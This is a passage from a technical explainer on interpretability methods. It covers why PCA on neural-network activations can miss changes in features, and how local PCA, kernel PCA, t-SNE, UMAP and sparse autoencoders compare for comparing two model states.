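The same calculation shows how little of the variance one feature can account for in a large layer. Suppose 40,960 features are spread evenly over 4096 dimensions, each active in one input out of a thousand. The variance is about 0.01 in every direction, and each feature contributes only a tenth of the variance along its own direction. If fine-tuning doubled how often one feature is active, the variance along its direction would rise by 10%. By the detection threshold given earlier, the first component would begin to align with this feature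 only with about 410,000 inputs. In real activations, where the variance is uneven, larger components would hide the change even with that many inputs.

Pairing the inputs helps greatly when only a few features change. Removing a single feature, for example, produces differences only along that feature's direction, even if the feature is rarely active. But when thousands of features change at once, the differences are themselves in superposition.

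Context can also spread one concept over many directions. If a concept varies along a different, perpendicular direction in each of 16 kinds of prompt, with a variance of 4 in each, the variance along each direction is only 0.25 in the pooled activations. The concept might be the leading component within every kind of prompt and still be missed by the pooled analysis.

The layout of the concepts can also change with the prompt. David and Fomin told two large models either that the seven weekdays form a new cycle or that they form a family tree. The activations for the seven words formed a ring after the first instruction and separated by tree level after the second. A test for loops that does not depend on the choice of axes found one only after the first instruction. Averaging each day's activations over both kinds of prompt would blend the two layouts into one that appears with neither.

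The wording of a prompt can move a whole layout in activation space without changing its shape. David and Fomin asked 36 types of question to a model that had learned a tree of arbitrary words. The type of question accounted for 97% of the variance in the words' positions, while the tree largely kept its shape. PCA on the raw activations would mostly have shown differences between question types.

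Gupta and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary web text and removed it. For each of about 33,000 excerpts ending in a weekday, they made seven versions, one ending in each day of the week, and subtracted the average of the seven. The scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the circle, and seven clear clusters appeared.

### Which nonlinear methods suit a comparison

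Analysts who suspect curved or sparse structure can choose from several other methods. To compare two states, they need a method that can map new points without refitting and that gives interpretable distances. To test a result by intervention, they also need a way to convert a point on the map back into a full activation.

| Method | New points | Distances | Way back to activations |
|---|---|---|---|
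| PCA | Exact | Straight-line, within the retained components | Exact within the flat space |
| Local PCA | Exact once the regions are fixed | Meaningful within a region | Exact within each region's flat space |
| Kernel PCA | Fixed formula | Depend on the kernel | Approximate |
| t-SNE | None in the standard version | Reliable only for close neighbours | None |
| UMAP | Approximate | Mostly reliable only for close neighbours | Approximate |
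| SAE | Fixed encoder | Depend on the dictionary | Linear decoder, with some error |
| Fitted curve | Nearest point on the curve | Length along the curve | Exact on the curve |

Local PCA divides activation space into regions and fits a separate PCA in each. It detects the change in the ring example, which ordinary PCA misses. In a 45° wedge of the Gaussian cloud, the first local component points outwards from the centre and explains 80% of the variance. After the change, it runs along the ring and explains 99%. The component turns by 90° in every wedge. The regions have to be the same in both states, and each needs enough inputs for a reliable fit.

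Kernel PCA replaces the dot products between activations with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, which is equivalent to running PCA on nonlinear functions of the units. If the kernel is the square of the dot product, these functions are x², y² and √2·xy for two units x and y. The three eigenvalues are 2, 2 and 2 for the Gaussian cloud, and 1, 1 and 0 for the ring. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to x² + y², which is constant on the ring. The choice of kernel determines which shapes the method can detect, and a point in the space of these functions need not correspond to any activation.

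Sarfati and colleagues applied kernel PCA to probes instead of activations. They trained a classifier to recognise each value of the mean and used the cosine similarities between the classifiers' weight vectors to find a smooth path through those vectors. Steering along this path kept the predicted spread stable between means of 300 and 500, but not over the whole range.

t-SNE, like UMAP, aims to keep close neighbours together. Both methods make clusters easy to see, but the gaps between clusters and their sizes can be misleading. Separate fits are not comparable either. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, used UMAP to follow a small network as it swung up a pole and balanced it, with and without some of its units. They fitted a new map for each ablation, and the intact network's activations came out slightly differently each time, although the numbers were identical.

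ICLR Blogposts recommends reusing a fitted map for ablation studies so that all conditions share the same coordinates. This is straightforward with PCA, but UMAP places a new point according to its nearest neighbours among the original points. If a change moved all the activations a long way in a new direction, UMAP would still tend to place them among the original points, so the map could hide the shift. Measuring the distance to those neighbours in the full activation space guards against this.

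SAEs suit sparse structure best, and their decoder maps features directly back to activations, but they describe curves less neatly. Engels and colleagues explain that two directions could rebuild a circle, but both would have to be active for most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training therefore tends to produce many directions around the circle, each covering a short stretch. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division along their character-count curves. A smooth movement along a curve then appears as a series of features switching on and off. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses groups of directions as units, and compares the two kinds of unit by colouring each point on a ring of months by the unit that contributes most to it.

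Before adopting any of these methods, an analyst can check whether the data has structure beyond its mean and covariance by running the method on both the real activations and artificial ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. PCA finds the same components in both sets, apart from sampling error. If the nonlinear method also gives much the same picture for both, what it shows was already in the mean and covariance.
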